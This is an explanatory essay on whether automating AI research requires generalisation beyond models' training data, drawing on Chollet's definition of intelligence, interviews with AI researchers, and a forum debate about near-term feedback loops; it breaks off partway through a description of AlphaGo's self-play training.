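# Does automating AI research require generalisation beyond the training distribution, and how much does this matter for near-term feedback loops?

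## What generalisation, memorised knowledge and a research feedback loop mean

Automating AI research means having AI systems do the work that produces better AI systems: proposing ideas, writing code, running experiments, reading the results and deciding what to try next. The idea goes back at least to the 1960s, when the mathematician I. J. Good wrote that the first machine smarter than people would set off an "intelligence explosion". OpenAI has now announced the goal of building an automated AI researcher by March 2028, according to *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026), a report on an expert workshop at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology.

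Whether companies can soon automate AI research with language models depends partly on how well the models handle problems unlike those in their training. Much AI research looks routine, but some of it involves things nobody has done before. Forecasters disagree about how much is routine and whether automating that part would be enough to speed up progress.

### How a language model learns, and what counts as familiar

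Developers make a language model in two main stages, the first of which is text prediction. They split a huge amount of text into short pieces called tokens, and at each position a neural network assigns a probability to every possible next token. Training then adjusts the network's parameters, its internal numbers, to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. (Formally, it lowers the average of −log p, where p is the probability the network gave that token.) A network that does this well over most published text stores many facts, as well as ways of solving problems, because the text includes worked solutions. "Memorised knowledge" includes these facts and methods as well as passages recalled word for word.

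The second stage is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). The model attempts tasks whose results a program can check, such as a maths problem with a known answer or code that must pass tests, and training makes the steps of successful attempts more likely. Developers also train models in other ways, for instance on human preferences between answers, but RLVR matters most here because it builds problem-solving skill wherever somebody can write an automatic check.

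The training distribution consists of the problems and data a model is trained on, together with problems statistically similar to them. A model generalises when it succeeds on a problem that was not in its training data. A problem is out of distribution to the extent that it differs from the training data in ways that matter for solving it.

These definitions are clear but hard to apply. In the textbook case, a developer trains a model on one distribution, users apply it to another, and problems arise when users bring cases that the training distribution hardly covers. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a theoretical treatment of deep learning, points out that the training mixture for language models is usually opaque, which makes it hard to say which uses the mixture covers. The distribution a model meets in use also includes the goals, the form of interaction and the scoring rule.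 For example, a model's training data could contain every fact that a research project needs but no example of anyone completing a project over several weeks.

Researchers who want an unambiguous case of input outside the training distribution have to build one. *At the Edge of Understanding* (2026) trained a small character-level model from scratch on simple stories written by GPT-4, then tested it on stories with typing errors, which the originals should not contain. No one can do that with a commercial model. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) gives a more everyday example of a prompt that may be unlikely in training data, the question of whether a pound of feathers or a pound of lead is heavier. Even that example is debatable, because versions of the riddle are common online.

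Closeness in wording is also a poor guide to whether a question is new. Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, searched the later-stage training data of Olmo 3, an openly documented model, for items that match a test question in content but share little of its wording. They then trained models further on such reworded duplicates. Scores rose on other questions from the same benchmark that the models had not trained on, but not on related benchmarks. Training on questions about similar topics gave no such gain. Spiesberger and colleagues call this shallow generalisation, which seems right. A model can therefore score well on questions that a check for exact copies would count as new, while generalising only slightly beyond its training data.

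### Four grades of novelty

Arguments about whether models "only" use what they have memorised tend to run several abilities together. Suppose that a company wants to reduce the cost of a training run. A model could help in four ways, each further from its training data than the one before:

1. Recall. An engineer asks for the usual settings for mixed-precision training, which does much of the arithmetic with shorter, less exact numbers to save time and memory. The model reproduces them from documentation.
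2. Application. The model gets mixed precision working in the company's private code, finds the few operations where the coarser numbers spoil the result, and leaves those at full precision. The method is old and the case is new.
3. Combination. The model puts mixed precision together with a different optimiser (the rule that turns errors into parameter changes) and a stricter filter on the data. The savings need not add up, and published results may say nothing about how these particular methods interact.
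4. Invention. The model comes up with a method, or a way of seeing the problem, that the literature does not contain. The transformer, the network design from 2017 on which most of today's language models rest, would have qualified at the time.

Nobody in the dispute thinks that recall alone could automate research, and few claim that current models invent reliably. The disagreement is about applying and combining known methods. If these are trained skills that models can repeat at scale, memorised knowledge could be enough to automate much of research, but it would be enough for far less if combining methods well takes an understanding that the training data does not supply.

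The upper boundary, between combination and invention, is also blurred. The transformer was built from parts that already existed, including attention, a mechanism by which a network weighs different parts of its input, so a sceptic about invention could call it a combination. Almost any advance can be described that way afterwards, but beforehand researchers lacked a reason to choose that arrangement over all the other possible ones.

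Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025) reports March 2024 interviews with five current or former employees of leading AI companies, whose accounts cover both incremental and fundamental advances. One saw many possible improvements in mixed precision and in tweaks to architecture, data, optimisers and settings, which mostly involve applying and combining known methods. Another expected a shift on the scale of the transformer within three to ten years. The interviews also indicate that some techniques fail on small models but work on large ones, so neither a person nor a model, however clever, can judge them from small trials.

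### Crystallised and fluid intelligence

People in this debate often borrow the terms "crystallised intelligence" and "fluid intelligence" from psychology. Crystallised intelligence is the knowledge and skill, explicit or not, that bears on a task, such as knowing the multiplication tables. Fluid intelligence is the ability to think something through on the spot, and it is mostly what someone uses to work out the rules of an unfamiliar game by watching it. *Knowledge reasoning and superintelligence*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, defines the terms roughly this way and applies them to both people and machines. Another online essay, *What if LLMs are mostly crystallized intelligence*, treats the two as ends of a continuum, with shallow rules of thumb at the crystallised end, and argues that language models have very weak fluid intelligence for their level of skill.

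The analogy with people fails here because a person has limited study time and memory. Somebody who has mastered a lot of physics by the age of 25 was probably quick to work out unfamiliar physics, so an exam that mainly tests knowledge also gives an employer some evidence of that ability. A model trains on far more text than anyone could read in a lifetime, and can store a great deal while being slow to work out anything new. The second essay describes its author's earlier expectation that human-level results on the SAT, the American college entrance test, would mean human-level general intelligence. Models then did very well on the SAT but remained mediocre at many other tasks.

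Fluid ability may also be more uneven in models than in people, strong in the fields that RLVR covered and much weaker outside them, though how sharply it falls off is an open empirical question. The ARC benchmarks try to measure this ability directly, using puzzles that François Chollet designed to test how well a system solves unfamiliar problems. According to a remark that Willison (2025) posted, passing the first benchmark shows that a system has some fluid intelligence but indicates little about how much.

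### What the work consists of, and how it could feed on itself

The most detailed list of the tasks in AI research and development (AI R&D) is in *Automation of AI R&D* (Owen, 2024), a study for the research organisation Epoch AI. Owen interviewed eight researchers and engineers about their daily work and what AI could take over. The table gives his breakdown of the tasks and his summary of the interviewees' views on automation.

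| Stage | Task | How easy to automate, in 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Creating hypotheses | High-level planning: research direction, ideas for improvements | Harder; needs deep reasoning and novel ideas |
| Creating hypotheses | Detailed planning: experiment plans, adapting ideas, priorities | Unclear; disagreement on how formulaic it is |
| Designing experiments | Prototype engineering: writing code, trying a change of architecture | Easier |
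| Designing experiments | Performance engineering: saving compute or memory, improving a dataset | Unclear |
| Designing experiments | Debugging | Easier; fixes are simple to verify |
| Running experiments | Organising large training runs: allocating compute, tracing hardware faults | Unclear; many details are missing from training data |
| Running experiments | Monitoring training runs | Easier; often repetitive |
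| Analysing results | Judging whether results support the hypothesis, and finding causes | Harder; novel situations, high reliability |

Research also involves communication and reading other people's work. Toner and colleagues arrange much the same activities as a ladder, from engineering at the bottom through conducting experiments and ideation to strategy and leadership at the top. In January 2026 they knew of no benchmark for the top two rungs, and they warn that evidence of progress there may not appear until shortly before full automation.

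The feedback loop has three steps. First, AI systems take over part of AI research. Second, the research produces a better model than people alone would have, or produces it sooner. Third, the company uses the better model to do more of the research tasks, or do them better, and the cycle repeats. Without the third step, automation raises productivity only once, as a faster compiler would. Toner and colleagues found that leading companies already use their own best models to help build the next ones, so some version of the loop exists. Whether it accelerates depends on the returns to research effort, meaning whether research labour grows faster than progress gets harder.

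### What researchers have said

Owen's eight participants disagreed widely about how quickly AI research would be automated. Two expected agents to carry out experiments from plain-language descriptions within five years, two expected only modest help from coding assistants, and four were in between. But all eight thought that automation over those five years would centre on implementation, such as coding and debugging, and that people would still create hypotheses and analyse results. In their accounts, planning takes little of a project's time, but a bad choice at the start can waste all the work that follows.

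When asked what stood in the way, four participants named reliability, four named open-ended planning, three named reasoning over long contexts, two named deep reasoning and two named novelty. Half of those who raised reliability or planning expected substantial improvement within five years, but nobody who raised deep reasoning or novelty did. Only two people named each of those last two obstacles, which is too few to support a conclusion, but the same split appears in the debate today.

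The two who brought up novelty also described tasks that can be outside the training distribution because nobody wrote them down. One pointed out that much of their work consisted of dealing with faults in large computing clusters, which a typical research paper would never mention. The other had reverse-engineered a chip's design to write faster code for it. A company could presumably bring many such tasks into the distribution by recording its own engineers' work, but this wouldn't help with ideas that no one has had.

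A year later, in August and September 2025, Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed a larger group of 25 researchers from the leading companies, universities and elsewhere for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026). Seventeen described roughly the same path, from coding tools to systems that handle parts of a project under human direction, and then to systems that run whole research cycles. Fifteen distinguished having ideas from executing them, and often expected having ideas to be harder. Two thought the difficulty was validation, because a model can produce thousands of ideas but the skill of telling which are good is scarce.

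The interviewees disagreed about whether anything stands in the way of automating AI research. One professor saw no obstacle to automating a doctoral student's work, describing it as a vast search over the choices that go into a model. A doctoral student doubted that current language models could produce paradigm-shifting ideas, partly because no one can identify such an idea in advance. A later account, *What to Do When AI Builds Its Own Successor* (Field, 2026), describes the disagreement as being about whether such ideas differ in degree or in kind from what models already do. Field notes that these ideas are hard to turn into training data because the right answers are known only in hindsight. Of the 21 interviewees who clearly addressed whether existing scaling trends would bring AI systems to the level of human AI researchers, 12 expected that they would.

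That majority deserves some caution because only 25 of 182 invited researchers took part, the sample was not random, and the team used an AI model to help classify people's positions. Company researchers mostly saw a clear path, while academics more often saw major obstacles. Company researchers have seen progress first-hand, but people who already see a clear path are also more likely to take jobs there.

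### Two separate questions

"Does automating AI research require far generalisation?" can mean two things, and the interviews suggest that the answers may differ. The first is whether full automation requires it. In full automation, AI systems have to handle every row of the table without people, including choosing a direction and interpreting surprising results. If progress sometimes needs an invention that models cannot supply, even by trying a very large number of combinations, the process slows down or waits for people.

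The other question is whether a useful early loop, with people still choosing the direction and models doing most of the engineering, requires generalisation beyond the training distribution. The answer depends heavily on how researchers spend their time now. One of Owen's participants thought that an agent able to run well-defined experiments would automate 60% of their time. If that work became instant and nothing else changed, the participant's work would take 40% as long, making them 2.5 times as fast. Another put the saving at only hours or days in a project of several months. Both estimates assume that the agent can reliably apply known methods in unfamiliar code, but not that it can invent anything. An early loop could still matter for full automation if it produces models that generalise better than the ones it started with.

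## The case that AI research needs generalisation to new problems

People who think that automating AI research requires far generalisation usually accept that models write good code and will write better code. They doubt that models can do the work that remains once code is cheap. Different writers supply different parts of the argument, which fit together like this:

1. Research at the frontier is by definition about what nobody knows yet, so no training data contains the answers.
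2. Each new model changes the conditions under which older findings held, so the findings that the data does contain go out of date.
3. Long, open-ended projects supply little training data, because there are few of them and they rarely leave a full record of the work.
4. Models do much worse on problems far from their training data than on problems close to it.
5. Automation therefore stalls at the tasks that decide progress, such as choosing what to study and making sense of an unexpected result.

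A high benchmark score does little to change the mind of someone who holds this view, because they can reply that the test resembled the training data. This also makes the view rather hard to test.

### Why Chollet does not count bought skill

The argument owes a lot to François Chollet, the designer of the ARC puzzles, who separates skill from intelligence. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) he defined intelligence as efficiency in acquiring skills on unknown tasks. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Series*, an overview from the organisation that runs the ARC benchmarks, gives the fuller definition, which covers a whole range of tasks and adjusts for three things:

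- Priors, meaning what the system knows about a task before it meets the task.
- Experience, meaning how much new and relevant information the system takes in while learning.
- Generalisation difficulty, meaning how far the situations that test the skill depart from the ones the system learned on.

Chollet also gave the definition a mathematical form. Without its weighting terms, a system that reaches a given level of skill on a task scores

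generalisation difficulty ÷ (priors + experience)

and its intelligence is the average of these scores over the range of tasks. The quantities come from algorithmic information theory, which measures the information in something by the length of the shortest program that produces it. Generalisation difficulty is then the share of the shortest good solution that someone would still have to supply after finding the shortest program that does best on the training examples. If that program already solves the test cases, the difficulty is zero.

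In an invented example, two systems learn to choose good settings for an unfamiliar kind of neural network and end up equally skilled. The difficulty is 0.4 for both. The first started with priors of 0.1 and needed experience of 0.1, so it scores 0.4 ÷ (0.1 + 0.1) = 2. The second started with priors of 0.3 and needed experience of 0.5, so it scores 0.4 ÷ (0.3 + 0.5) = 0.5. If a company trained a third system on every kind of network it would ever meet, the difficulty would fall almost to zero and the score would fall with it, however good the system's choices were.

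This is why Chollet doesn't count skill that developers get from training data. With unlimited data or built-in knowledge, developers can "buy" as much skill as they like, as ARC Prize puts it, and the result reveals little about what the system could do without that help. According to The Decoder's *François Chollet on the end of scaling*, he compares skill to travelling on an existing road network and intelligence to building roads to new places. He also sides with AI founder John McCarthy, who thought of AI as solving new problems without preparation, over fellow founder Marvin Minsky, who thought of it as automating tasks that people already do.

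*On a measure of intelligence* (2024) is a dialogue about Chollet's proposed definition of intelligence. The speaker who answers the questions doubts that something as sprawling as intelligence reduces to efficiency in acquiring skills, but finds it hard to deny that such efficiency is one manifestation of it. The argument about AI research probably needs only this weaker claim.

A bigger difficulty is that Chollet's definition rates a system by how it acquired its skill, while a company that wants research done cares only whether the system has the skill. Automating AI research is a goal of Minsky's kind. ARC Prize itself calls automating most economically valuable work a useful goal but the wrong measure of intelligence. By the same reasoning, a system could automate a great deal of research and still score badly on Chollet's measure.

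So the argument needs a further claim, that skill gained through extensive practice isn't enough for research. ARC Prize makes a claim like this. It grants that today's systems can take over a lot of valuable work, but holds that so far only people make open-ended discoveries, and that a system would need general abilities to reason and acquire skills before it could speed up innovation. This may be true, but it doesn't follow from the definition. It would be true if nobody could supply enough practice for a system to learn the skills that research needs, which is a question about data.

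### From closed tasks to open projects

*What if LLMs are mostly crystallized intelligence*, a 2026 post on the online forum LessWrong, considers a scenario in which progress in fluid intelligence is slow and models improve mostly where they have relevant training data. Companies would then have to collect or generate data field by field, and models would become very good in the favoured fields without improving much elsewhere.

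AI research would be one of the favoured fields. The author expects significant progress there because coding supplies plenty of data and the companies deliberately train their models for AI R&D. But the author warns against reading too much into measurements by METR, an organisation that tests how long a task AI agents can complete, based on the time a skilled person would need. Forecasters often extend METR's trend to projects that take weeks or months, then conclude that models will be able to do research.

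There are two reasons to be careful about this. First, longer tasks have less training data and rely more on fluid intelligence. A model may have learned all the right rules of thumb for a month-long project and still be unable to work out which to apply, or in what order. Second, METR's tasks are fairly closed, with a clear goal and a way to tell whether the agent reached it. Open-ended tasks, such as deciding whether a strange result is worth following up, may be much harder than closed tasks of the same length, such as fixing a program so that it passes its tests.

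The author imagines METR's measure reaching one month while companies still have only a very good set of AI assistants, and nothing like a senior researcher who could join a team. The companies would still have to wait for expensive experiments to finish, one after another, and their AI tools would only moderately improve the choice of experiments. They might reach a tenfold speed-up after years of gruelling work. The author rightly calls this much slower than *AI 2027*, a published scenario in which automated research leads to superintelligence within a few years, though a tenfold speed-up would still be enormous by ordinary standards.

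This author sees two possible futures, depending on whether AI merely speeds up AI research or comes to dominate it. In the first case, models make programmers more productive and code more efficient but never surpass the best researchers overall. Progress then depends on computing power for experiments and on research taste, the expert's sense of which experiments are worth running. In the second case, models learn the underlying principles of AI research and move smoothly from being useful to being better than anyone. One reason to take the second case seriously is that models might not share the limits of the best human experts, who have good intuitions about neural networks but have small working memories and are poorly suited to picturing spaces with a vast number of dimensions.

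The post is milder than the five-step argument in two ways. Its author gives only about a 20% chance that this dynamic seriously slows AI progress compared with forecasts such as those of the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*. The author also thinks a delay is more likely than a permanent stall, because in both cases their best guess is that improved AI research eventually finds a new approach that can scale to superhuman fluid intelligence, probably quite soon.

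### Automating a process that may not lead to general intelligence

The commenter Tsvi takes a stronger position in a discussion under a post by Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher who expects companies to automate AI research before models match people in fluid intelligence. Tsvi mainly argues that if today's research process would not itself lead to artificial general intelligence (AGI), automating it would only produce more of the same kinds of results, faster, and would not set off an intelligence explosion.

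Those who disagree with Tsvi reply that automating routine work would free the best researchers to look for whatever is missing. Tsvi answers that the same reasoning applies to the Industrial Revolution, computers, compilers, the internet and Google. Each freed a great deal of human effort and probably brought AGI closer, but nobody could have used that fact to predict when AGI would arrive.

Tsvi also expects human judgement to remain the bottleneck, limiting progress to perhaps twice today's speed. This follows from Amdahl's law, the rule from computing behind the 2.5-fold figure for Owen's participant. If a share p of the work becomes instant, the whole goes 1 ÷ (1 − p) times as fast, so a limit of two means that people keep the tasks that take up half of the time today. Tsvi offers the number as a loose guess, and the discussion doesn't establish that half is the right share.

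Tsvi attributes the success of simple ideas over the past decade mainly to the training data, which would explain how they could work so well even if the current process leads away from general intelligence. People had already put an enormous amount of general ability into text, and language models turned out to be a surprisingly easy way to extract it. On this reading, the successes are evidence about how much could be extracted, but only weak evidence that anyone knows how to build the kind of mind that wrote the text. Someone extending the trend should then expect more extraction but little progress in fluid intelligence. Tsvi gives a probability of roughly 1 to 5% to various routes by which AGI might arrive within ten years.

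Tsvi also argues that the optimistic story is circular. For large numbers of automated researchers to discover how to build fluid intelligence, they would have to be better than human researchers at the relevant work, and he thinks it is unclear how they could be while relying mostly on crystallised intelligence. Greenblatt denies that this is circular, because he thinks a lot more research of today's kind would be enough to make the discovery.

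Tsvi's conditional seems right, and it is a useful reply to anyone who infers "superintelligence soon" directly from "AI does the work of AI companies". But the dispute is about whether its condition holds. One of Tsvi's opponents argues that many scientific discoveries still lay between people and AGI when compilers were invented, whereas now there may be one or two, or only engineering. Neither side can prove how many remain, because nobody can count discoveries that haven't been made. Still, anyone who assigns a high probability to a fast intelligence explosion needs a reason to think the number is small, and Tsvi is right to keep asking for one.

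Tsvi proposes testing models the way people judge human thinkers, by whether they produce new concepts that others go on to use in science or industry. One reply is that this tests models under a handicap, because companies switch off their learning before release, and a brilliant person who could form no new memories would also invent few concepts. Tsvi agrees that models gain concepts of a kind during training, but disputes that they have or use them the way people do.

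### How well the premises hold

Frontier research is about the unknown by definition, but that does little to show that automating it requires generalisation to new problems. A team that trains a model on a new mixture of data doesn't know what the result will be, but the problem is familiar and the team knows exactly how to find out. Training data never contains the answer to an open question, for people or for machines, so the case depends on how often the data also lacks a method for finding the answer.

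There is some evidence that new models overturn old findings. The company researchers Forethought interviewed described techniques that fail on small models but work on large ones. Human researchers' experience goes out of date too, but the problem is worse for AI models if they need many more examples than people do to relearn what works. Experiments on the largest models are expensive, so a company can run only a few, and an AI can't practise a million times when each attempt is a major training run. Chollet's emphasis on efficient learning is most relevant to AI research because of this limit, which is probably the strongest part of the case.

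The shortage of data on long projects is also an empirical matter. Another commenter under Greenblatt's post gives rough figures for training, in which a model predicts the next token about ten trillion times, then works through perhaps ten million short puzzles, bugs and questions. Users then ask it to do original research lasting days, although it has never had to learn and adapt for that long. The figures are only illustrative, but few people would dispute the imbalance.

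It is less clear what the imbalance explains. Greenblatt thinks that people who had only ever done varied school projects of about eight hours would struggle with a year-long project at first and then probably succeed. The other commenter doubts this, having taught university students who had written only short essays and found serious long papers hard. If Greenblatt is right about people, a lack of long examples is only part of the models' problem, and they also learn too slowly from the project itself. The premise that models lack long examples could also weaken fast, because companies can produce more long tasks and train on them.

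There is good evidence that models do worse on problems unlike their training data, but how much worse is not well established. In *Understanding LLMs' Fluid Intelligence Deficiency*, Wu (2025) traced language models' failures on ARC puzzles to difficulty combining skills, unfamiliarity with the puzzles' abstract format, and having to produce answers strictly from left to right. Of these, difficulty combining skills bears most directly on research. Trouble with an unfamiliar format is also a real failure, but a developer could fix it without making the model any better at thinking. The models tested were also older, and ARC scores have risen a great deal since.

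Spiesberger and colleagues found a similar weakness. Practice on reworded test questions improved results on the same benchmark but not on related ones. However, the LessWrong post lists several observations that are hard to reconcile with a sharp drop. Language models play the negotiation game Diplomacy well without special training for it. Their chess improved a lot after 2023, although the number of chess games in their basic training data probably changed little. They also do better when they have longer to reason, which would be odd if they only looked up stored rules of thumb.

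The interpretation of that last observation depends on how fluid intelligence is defined. *Knowledge reasoning and superintelligence* defines a system's crystallised intelligence as what it achieves with very little thought, such as a single pass through the network, and its fluid intelligence as the improvement it gets from using its full capacity to think. A model that solves a hard but familiar kind of maths problem after an hour of reasoning shows plenty of fluid intelligence by this definition, but may show little by Chollet's, because it was trained on millions of similar problems. Some disagreements about whether models have fluid intelligence are probably only disagreements about the definition.

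### Whether automation would stall

Most human researchers spend their careers adapting and combining methods that other people invented. Sceptics often add that models only recombine what they have learned, but if that ruled out frontier research for models, it would rule it out for most human researchers too.

Chollet's own plans are consistent with this. According to The Decoder, he wants to build a system with a growing library of reusable building blocks, and his lab, Ndea, is working on it. For each new problem, a neural network would identify promising blocks and a search procedure would assemble them into a program tailored to that problem. The new roads in his analogy would consist largely of old materials. He expects an intelligent system to find the right arrangement with little extra training and to add new abstractions to the library as it goes.

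A sceptic can argue more carefully that many people recombine known methods, but a good researcher picks a promising combination after seeing a few results, and the field occasionally depends on somebody adding a new building block. This position is reasonable, but narrower than the original claim. It accepts that a system that combines known methods well could do most of the daily work of AI research, but not choose the direction or produce the rare invention.

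This would lead to a stall only if two more things were true: the tasks that decide progress are the ones far from the training data, and there is no other way to get them done. Owen's interviews give the first assumption some support, since planning takes little of a project's time but a bad plan can waste the rest. The second is false in the near term, because companies still employ people who can choose the direction while models carry out the work. Research is then limited by how fast those people make decisions and how long their experiments take, but it could still be much faster than today. It would stall only if a company also tried to remove those people, and its models could neither make the same choices nor make up for this by trying a very large number of options.

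## The case that memorised knowledge at scale can automate research first

A model that cannot tell which ideas are promising may still make progress if it can try far more of them than people can and brings more stored knowledge to each attempt than any researcher has. Some people who expect early automation think this would be enough to take over today's AI research, and that the automated research would then develop whatever ability to handle unfamiliar problems the models still lacked.

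Ryan Greenblatt's version of this argument is the most useful because he agrees with the sceptics about current models. He thinks these models aren't very smart yet and compensate with very broad knowledge and strong rules of thumb, most of which work in only one field. He also thinks their speed makes them look cleverer than they are, because people who think quickly tend to be intelligent in other ways too. Even so, he expects AI systems to be able to do all of AI research before they match people in fluid intelligence.

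### Greenblatt's forecast

In an online post, Greenblatt gave a 50% chance that AI systems will be able to do all AI R&D within five and a half years, and a 25% chance within two and a half. The post probably dates from around February 2026, when Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6, because people replying to it treat that model as current. The forecast is about what the systems could do, and companies might take longer to hand the work over. Unless governments step in, he expects AI to overtake people at everything, including fluid intelligence, between three months and four years after that.

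Greenblatt divides fluid intelligence into short-run adaptation and long-run learning, and thinks models are relatively better at adaptation. An agent adapts when it meets an unfamiliar error message and tries fixes until one works. An engineer learns over the long run when four months on a project give them a feel for which of its results to trust.

He expects the systems that automate research to have much stronger fluid intelligence than today's models, after heavy training on the relevant tasks, so he doesn't claim that they will run on memory alone. He still expects their mix of strengths to be unlike any person's. By the time models match people in general fluid intelligence, he expects them to be far better than people in most fields, because they will have trained for much longer and have other advantages.

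When Tsvi, the sceptical commenter, asked how much each of his reasons counted, Greenblatt gave rough weights:

- 50% for extrapolating current trends towards the automation of AI research as people do it now.
- 25% for the expectation that huge numbers of AI systems able to do that research would find a way to human-level fluid intelligence.
- 25% for extrapolating current trends towards human-level fluid intelligence directly.

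The weights measure how much each reason matters to his view, not how probable it is. He bases the most heavily weighted reason on METR's time horizons, his own impression of how models handle the research tasks he gives them, and what he sees from other people. He also allows for AI having already sped up some of the work, and defers somewhat to other forecasters.

His forecasts have moved a lot. In 2025 he roughly halved his probability of full automation within three years, in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, published by Redwood Research, the AI safety organisation where he works. In April 2026 he nearly doubled his probability of full automation by the end of 2028, from around 15% to a bit below 30%, in Redwood's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (SWE is software engineering).

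The April post concerns very large programming tasks that need little new thinking and whose results are easy to check. Greenblatt expected that by the end of 2026 models would succeed half the time at such tasks, even those that would take a person years or decades. Stored skill should help most with this kind of work, so the forecast fits his account of models well, but it is much weaker evidence about research whose results are hard to check. He also describes his guesses as unstable, so the difference between 25% and 30% means little.

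*Q2.5 2026 timelines update* (2026) quotes his private estimate that AI multiplied AI R&D labour by 1.7 in 2026. His forecast of full automation therefore depends on a large further change, which he expects to come mostly from methods like today's.

### Trying the obvious next idea

Another commenter in the same discussion, Eli, argues that the way AI research is already done suits models. Researchers list 20 obvious things to try next and then try them, which he describes as throwing spaghetti at the wall. People in the field jokingly call this "grad-student descent", a pun on gradient descent, the method that adjusts a network's parameters in small steps. Eli thinks large numbers of AI agents could do this search faster than graduate students.

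Eli gives three examples of simple ideas that drove the past few years of progress. Companies trained bigger models on more data, and trained models on automatically generated maths and programming problems. They also wrote software that calls a model repeatedly so that it can act as an agent. This failed at first, but worked once they had better models, better software and training inside that software. Eli is not an AI researcher, but says he had all three ideas years before the companies got them working. He doesn't think he could have invented attention without much more technical expertise.

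Eli's argument relies partly on hindsight. He remembers the obvious ideas that succeeded, but a fair test would also include the ideas that looked equally obvious at the time and failed. A long list of failures wouldn't refute him, because a company with enough AI agents could tolerate the wasted effort of thinking them up and coding them. But it would also have to pay for the experiments, and a low success rate makes that expensive. The argument is therefore stronger evidence that much of AI research needs little originality than that automation would make it cheap.

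Eli thinks there is at least a 50% chance that the current approach will lead to AI that can outmanoeuvre people strategically, without any innovation bigger than the 2017 transformer paper. Another commenter objects that this threshold is hard to apply, which makes the forecast harder to score, since attention already existed and removing the other parts of the network was not such a strange thing to try. This objection also supports Eli's general case.

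### How much of research is software engineering

The policy writer Dean Ball set out a related case in February 2026, in *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)*. He asks readers to accept that substantial automation is near on the strength of four premises:

1. AI research consists largely of finding optimisations in complex software, designing and testing experiments on how to train models, and building the software through which people use them.
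2. A great deal of this comes down to software engineering.
3. Models are not geniuses yet but are reaching high levels of human competence.
4. Company leaders are serious about automating research soon, and their staff are telling the truth when they report that AI already writes much of their code.

The argument depends mostly on its second premise. Once somebody has decided to compare two mixtures of training data, the remaining work is mainly engineering, such as writing the code, launching the runs, fixing what breaks and plotting the results. Deciding to study data, or that a small difference deserves a larger run, is not engineering in the same sense. Ball's list includes both designing experiments and testing them, and models may be much better at the testing.

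Automation is usually measured by the share of working time it covers, which makes it easy to overlook how much the remaining work matters. Eli thinks AI agents can already do almost all human mental work, weighted by the time people spend on it, or will be able to after a few more doublings of METR's time horizon. But Owen's interviews suggested that planning matters far more than its small share of researchers' time would imply. An agent that did the work that takes up 95% of a researcher's hours might still depend on a person for the most important decisions. Ball's premises support a large fall in the hours people must work, but only weakly support removing people entirely.

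Daniel Paleka accepts this limit but argues that a large speed-up is still possible. In *AIs being bad at AI research says nothing about acceleration*, he writes that nobody knows how to train research taste well, because evidence about whether an idea was good is sparse and arrives late. But companies can train models to turn instructions into code, launch experiments, catch suspicious logic, spot anomalies in data and flag runs that go wrong. These tasks take up much of a researcher's time and allow clear rewards. Companies could also train models on recordings of their own researchers at work. None of this needs a new idea in machine learning, so a test of whether models can do research alone would miss most of the acceleration he describes.

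How far better engineering can take AI progress depends partly on how many improvements of the familiar kind remain. Ball describes the pessimistic view as one of diminishing returns, with ten times the computing power perhaps raising a model's reliability from 90% to 99%, and the next tenfold increase raising it only to 99.9%. Optimists reply that many easy improvements remain. Ball cites a claim by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, that human researchers at a single company make a given amount of computing power go about four times as far each year. Some of these gains come from small changes to a model's architecture, which a well-read engineer can make without great originality. However, the fourfold rate describes past progress and doesn't show how many such changes are left.

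### Breadth, numbers and correction

Nobody can read the whole literature on machine learning, and few researchers know everything in their own company's archive of experiments. A model trained on both could connect a trick from one field with a problem in another, or flag that a colleague tried the same thing two years ago. Much of human expertise also consists of recognising that a new problem resembles an old one. A model that had memorised enough old problems could get further this way than any person, and would need to reason from scratch less often.

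Knowing the relevant facts doesn't guarantee using them well, though. The Chinese company Moonshot published its K2 Thinking model's reasoning on a question that described an actor through a list of clues and asked for the name of one of his characters. The model soon found someone who fitted many of the clues, but not the one about starring in a film about an alien invasion. That should have ruled him out, but the model went back through his films and rejected him again nearly half a dozen times. It eventually found the right answer, which also shows how persistence can make up for poor judgement when each attempt takes few resources.

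Another commenter under Greenblatt's post thinks the missing skill may be a matter of timing. Models can carry out the individual mental steps a smart person would take, such as listing the constraints or checking a new hypothesis against old evidence, and can chain two or three together, but they often fail to use a step at the right moment without a prompt. A harness could help by running a second model that checks for known mistakes. Tsvi doubts this would be enough, because he thinks the steps people can observe are a small part of thinking and much of the important work happens in leaps they can't see even in themselves.

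Models also have numbers on their side. Ball expects each leading company's effective workforce to grow from thousands to tens of thousands and then hundreds of thousands within a year or two, almost all of it AI. Suppose that one attempt at a problem has a 1% chance of success. If 300 copies make independent attempts, the chance that at least one succeeds is

1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 95%.

It is generous to assume that the copies' attempts are independent, because copies of one model share the same training and many of the same blind spots. If the model has no chance of finding the right approach, running 300 copies won't help. But a sceptic who relies on this has to claim that the chance is practically zero, which is a stronger claim than saying that models have poor research taste.

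Running AI models in large numbers helps most when mediocre judgement is good enough. A company could use a small model to score every document in its training data for quality and difficulty, and to flag contradictions. People could judge any one document better, but there are too many documents, and each matters too little to justify paying someone to read it.

Researchers don't need to be right on the first attempt, because experiments expose many of their mistakes. Training can also make a model better at checking its own work, and small gains in reliability compound over a long task. If every step must succeed and errors are independent, a model that gets 95% of its steps right completes a five-step task 77% of the time and a fifty-step task only 8% of the time. At 99% per step, the figures are 95% and 61%. A trained habit of checking could therefore let a model finish much longer tasks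 without making it any better at unfamiliar problems. It would help less if the project was badly chosen, because every step can succeed and the result can still be useless.

### How AlphaGo turned thinking into stored knowledge

The phrase "memorised knowledge" suggests a fixed stock that a model can only use up. DeepMind's Go-playing programs, beginning with AlphaGo, show how a system can add to its own stock. Simplifying a little, because DeepMind changed the details between versions, the process goes like this:

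1. A neural network studies records of games between expert players until it can suggest plausible moves at a glance. The program also learns to estimate who is winning.
2. A search procedure uses those suggestions to explore how the game might continue. By looking ahead, it often finds a better move than the network's first choice.
3. The program plays many games against itself, and the rules of Go determine who won.
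4. Training adjusts the network towards the moves that the search preferred and towards more accurate estimates of who is winning.
5. The next search begins with better suggestions, so the same amount of looking ahead finds still better moves.

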